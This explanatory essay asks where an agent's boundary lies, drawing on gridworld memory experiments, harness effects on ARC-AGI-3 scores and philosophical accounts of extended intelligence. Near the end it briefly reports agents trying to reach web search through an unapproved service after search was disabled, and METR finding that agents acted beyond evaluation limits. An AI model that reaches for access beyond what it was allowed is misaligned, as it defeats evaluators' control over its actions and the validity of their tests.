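| Nothing but dots | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

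An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did as well as one with 400 weights that couldn't. Martin and colleagues say that an agent *externalises memory* when it would need more capacity to do equally well without an artifact, such as the visible path.

But the researchers drew the shortest path themselves, so it works more like a signpost than a memory. Random paths and landmarks also helped most of the agents, perhaps because they made places easier to tell apart. The fading trail is the fairest test because it came from the agent's own movements, but the evidence for it is weaker. Agents with 256 weights and a trail beat agents with 400 weights and no trail, but the larger agents happened to do worse than the smaller ones even when neither had a trail. Among agents of the same size, those with a trail did about 11 per cent better.

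The number of weights also determined how much an agent could see. With 16 weights, it saw only a quarter of the cell it was standing on. A second set of tests avoided this problem by giving the full image to neural networks of different sizes. The shortest path usually helped these networks too, raising the average from 3,733 to 4,191 in those with two layers of 16 units.

The agents were not rewarded for leaving or following a trail, so they used trails only because it helped them reach the goal. Martin and colleagues argue that the trail meets three conditions philosophers have proposed for external memory: it is useful, it can change, and learning selects what is relevant in it. The trail is still a poor match for Otto's notebook, because the agent has to return to a place to read what it left there.

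Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the trail is part of the environment because the agent can't stop it from fading. A designer can accept that and still provide a trail so that the agent needs fewer weights. An explanation of how the agent finds its way has to include the trail, whether or not it counts as part of the agent.

### Four boundaries for a language-model agent

By itself, a language model only predicts the next token of a text. Developers make it into an agent by adding a *harness*, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes as the software that gives a model tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. The paper distinguishes the harness from the model's own abilities and from the code that the agent writes for itself as it works. It is hard to say whether this code is part of the agent, because the agent wrote it, as Otto wrote his notebook,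 but it is stored in files that other programs may be able to change.

At least four boundaries are reasonable:

| Inside the boundary | An action | An observation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One token | The text so far |
| The model and its prompt | A whole reply, or a request to use a tool | A new message, or what the tool returned |
| The model and its harness | A move in a game, or a command sent to another computer | The new screen, or the command's output |
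| The whole deployment, with its accounts, operators and other agents | A finished piece of work, or a payment | A customer's request, or news of a change in the world |

A model's private reasoning is a series of actions under the first boundary and an internal process under the others. The boundary also affects how failures are counted. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes software that a nonprofit uses to connect language models to a set of games. The model names a move and, for one kind of move, gives two coordinates from 0 to 63. If its reply is in the wrong format, the harness tries again. The faulty reply counts as an action if the boundary is around the model and its prompt, but not if it is around the harness. The choice of boundary therefore affects any score that depends on the number of actions, including the score on these games.

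### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. A system scores well if it completes the levels in few moves compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness.

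The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a model's own developer designed. For Astra, it kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

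| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter was also cheaper. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the runs with the adapter used about half as many tokens.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in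 higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a large effect in the same direction.

With the Standard harness, Astra is somewhat like Otto. It has to write down whatever it will need later, so its score of 62.7 per cent reflects skill at keeping notes as well as at working out games. It kept good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. With the adapter, Astra is more like Inga, and the score measures the model together with the memory OpenAI designed for it.

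ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker the same procedure, so that none gains from extra information or strategy. It has good reason to be careful about harnesses. The Decoder reports an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Most of the credit for the high score belongs to the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter is different because it keeps a model's reasoning but adds no information about the games.

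Which score matters depends on the question. Someone choosing a product will want to know how Astra performs with its own memory. Someone studying whether it can infer unfamiliar rules should also give more weight to the adapter score, because a failure with the Standard harness may only be a failure to write the right note. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing only the harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort by about 36 points.

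ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

### What a harness adds

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested smaller changes to a harness while keeping the model and its general-purpose tools the same. His agent, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and attempted 106 mazes and 89 practical tasks on a command line. One version of the prompt told the agent to continue until it had finished, while the other told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A script responded to these reports only by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to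 carry on.

The second prompt raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. It also improved the maze score in seven of eight comparisons. On the command-line tasks, the changes were small, some positive and some negative.

Rodionov then compared these general agents with two that he had adapted to ARC-AGI-3. In one, a script restarted a lost game so that the model didn't have to. The other also organised the records by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked. Neither contained rules or solutions that the general agent lacked.

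| ARC-AGI-3 score, in per cent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| Told to stop and report | 34.9 | 91.0 |
| Scripted restarts added | 45.9 | 93.3 |
| Fully adapted to ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2 | 97.9 |

The general agent already knew when it should restart a game, yet it scored higher when a script made that decision. Whether the agent itself improved depends on what we count as part of it. If the agent includes the harness, restarting is still one of its actions, and the higher score means the agent got better. If the agent is only the model, restarting became something the environment does, so the score rose without the agent improving.

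The gap between the fully adapted agent and the general one that stopped to report shrank from 18 points with the weaker model to 7 with the stronger one. That fits Sutton's expectation that general methods will overtake hand-built help, although scores close to 100 leave little room for a gap. The better agents also used more computation. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the fully adapted agent cost nearly seven times as much as the simplest one. Rodionov acknowledges that his experiments can't separate the effect of better procedures from that of additional reasoning. Giving every agent the same budget would help show which matters more.

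Easy access to a record like Otto's notebook does not always help an agent. In some runs, the agent worked through seven practice mazes before the one that counted, and kept its files and conversation. GPT-5.5 did worse in these runs than it had without practice, at both levels of effort and with both prompts.

Rodionov's own boundary also had a gap. He had switched off web search, but in 15 of 8,424 runs the agent tried to search through another service that he hadn't known was available. He discarded every batch of results that contained such an attempt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had acted beyond an evaluation's intended limits, so a running system may not stay within the boundary assumed in its design.

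### Intelligence in a context

Barack and Jaegle draw a more radical conclusion from the influence of surroundings, arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and illustrate their view with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb that someone screws in. No part can do this alone, so the disposition belongs to all three as a system.

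Barack and Jaegle apply the same test to their own versions of Otto. In Manhattan, he eventually reaches a museum even without a notebook, because the regular streets limit how badly he can get lost, but he gets there faster with one. A man with the same disease who is in a wood without his phone can't find his car at all. They argue that if the ability to navigate belonged to the man alone, he would still have it in the wood.

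The plant is a problem for this argument, as they recognise. Otto can't navigate without oxygen either, and nobody wants to count oxygen as part of an intelligent system. They therefore add a condition that excludes whatever is present across different types of task. This rules out oxygen, which is also necessary for tennis and arithmetic, but still counts the street grid as part of the system.

This condition gives odd results for tools with many uses. Otto's notebook may help him with appointments, shopping and names. Such constant use makes the notebook more like a memory for Clark and Chalmers, but more like oxygen for Barack and Jaegle. A harness that manages memory for every task would likewise fall outside the intelligent system, while a program written for a single game would fall inside. Barack and Jaegle don't claim that their two conditions together are necessary or sufficient,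 and they expect difficult cases. They also take the agent for granted, as a policy and whatever carries it out, so their account extends the standard boundary without replacing it.

Barack and Jaegle infer that it makes little sense to compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts. But an engineer choosing between two models has to compare them, and can do so by putting both in the same context. Barack and Jaegle's account allows this. They liken a context to an equation for a line, in which we fix the slope and let other quantities vary. In the same way, once we fix the city and the destination, we can count how often Otto arrives with and without his notebook.

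A fixed context is not necessarily neutral. Barack and Jaegle note that animals have often failed laboratory tests because the conditions were so unlike their natural ones, and the Standard harness may similarly put a model at a disadvantage if its developers trained it to rely on retained reasoning. In Rodionov's mazes, the context even changed which model scored higher. At the same effort setting, with the simpler prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 63.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.4 on single mazes. After the practice mazes, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.6. The differences are small, and each average comes from only three rounds of testing. But the same reversal appeared with the other prompt, so neither model was simply better at mazes.
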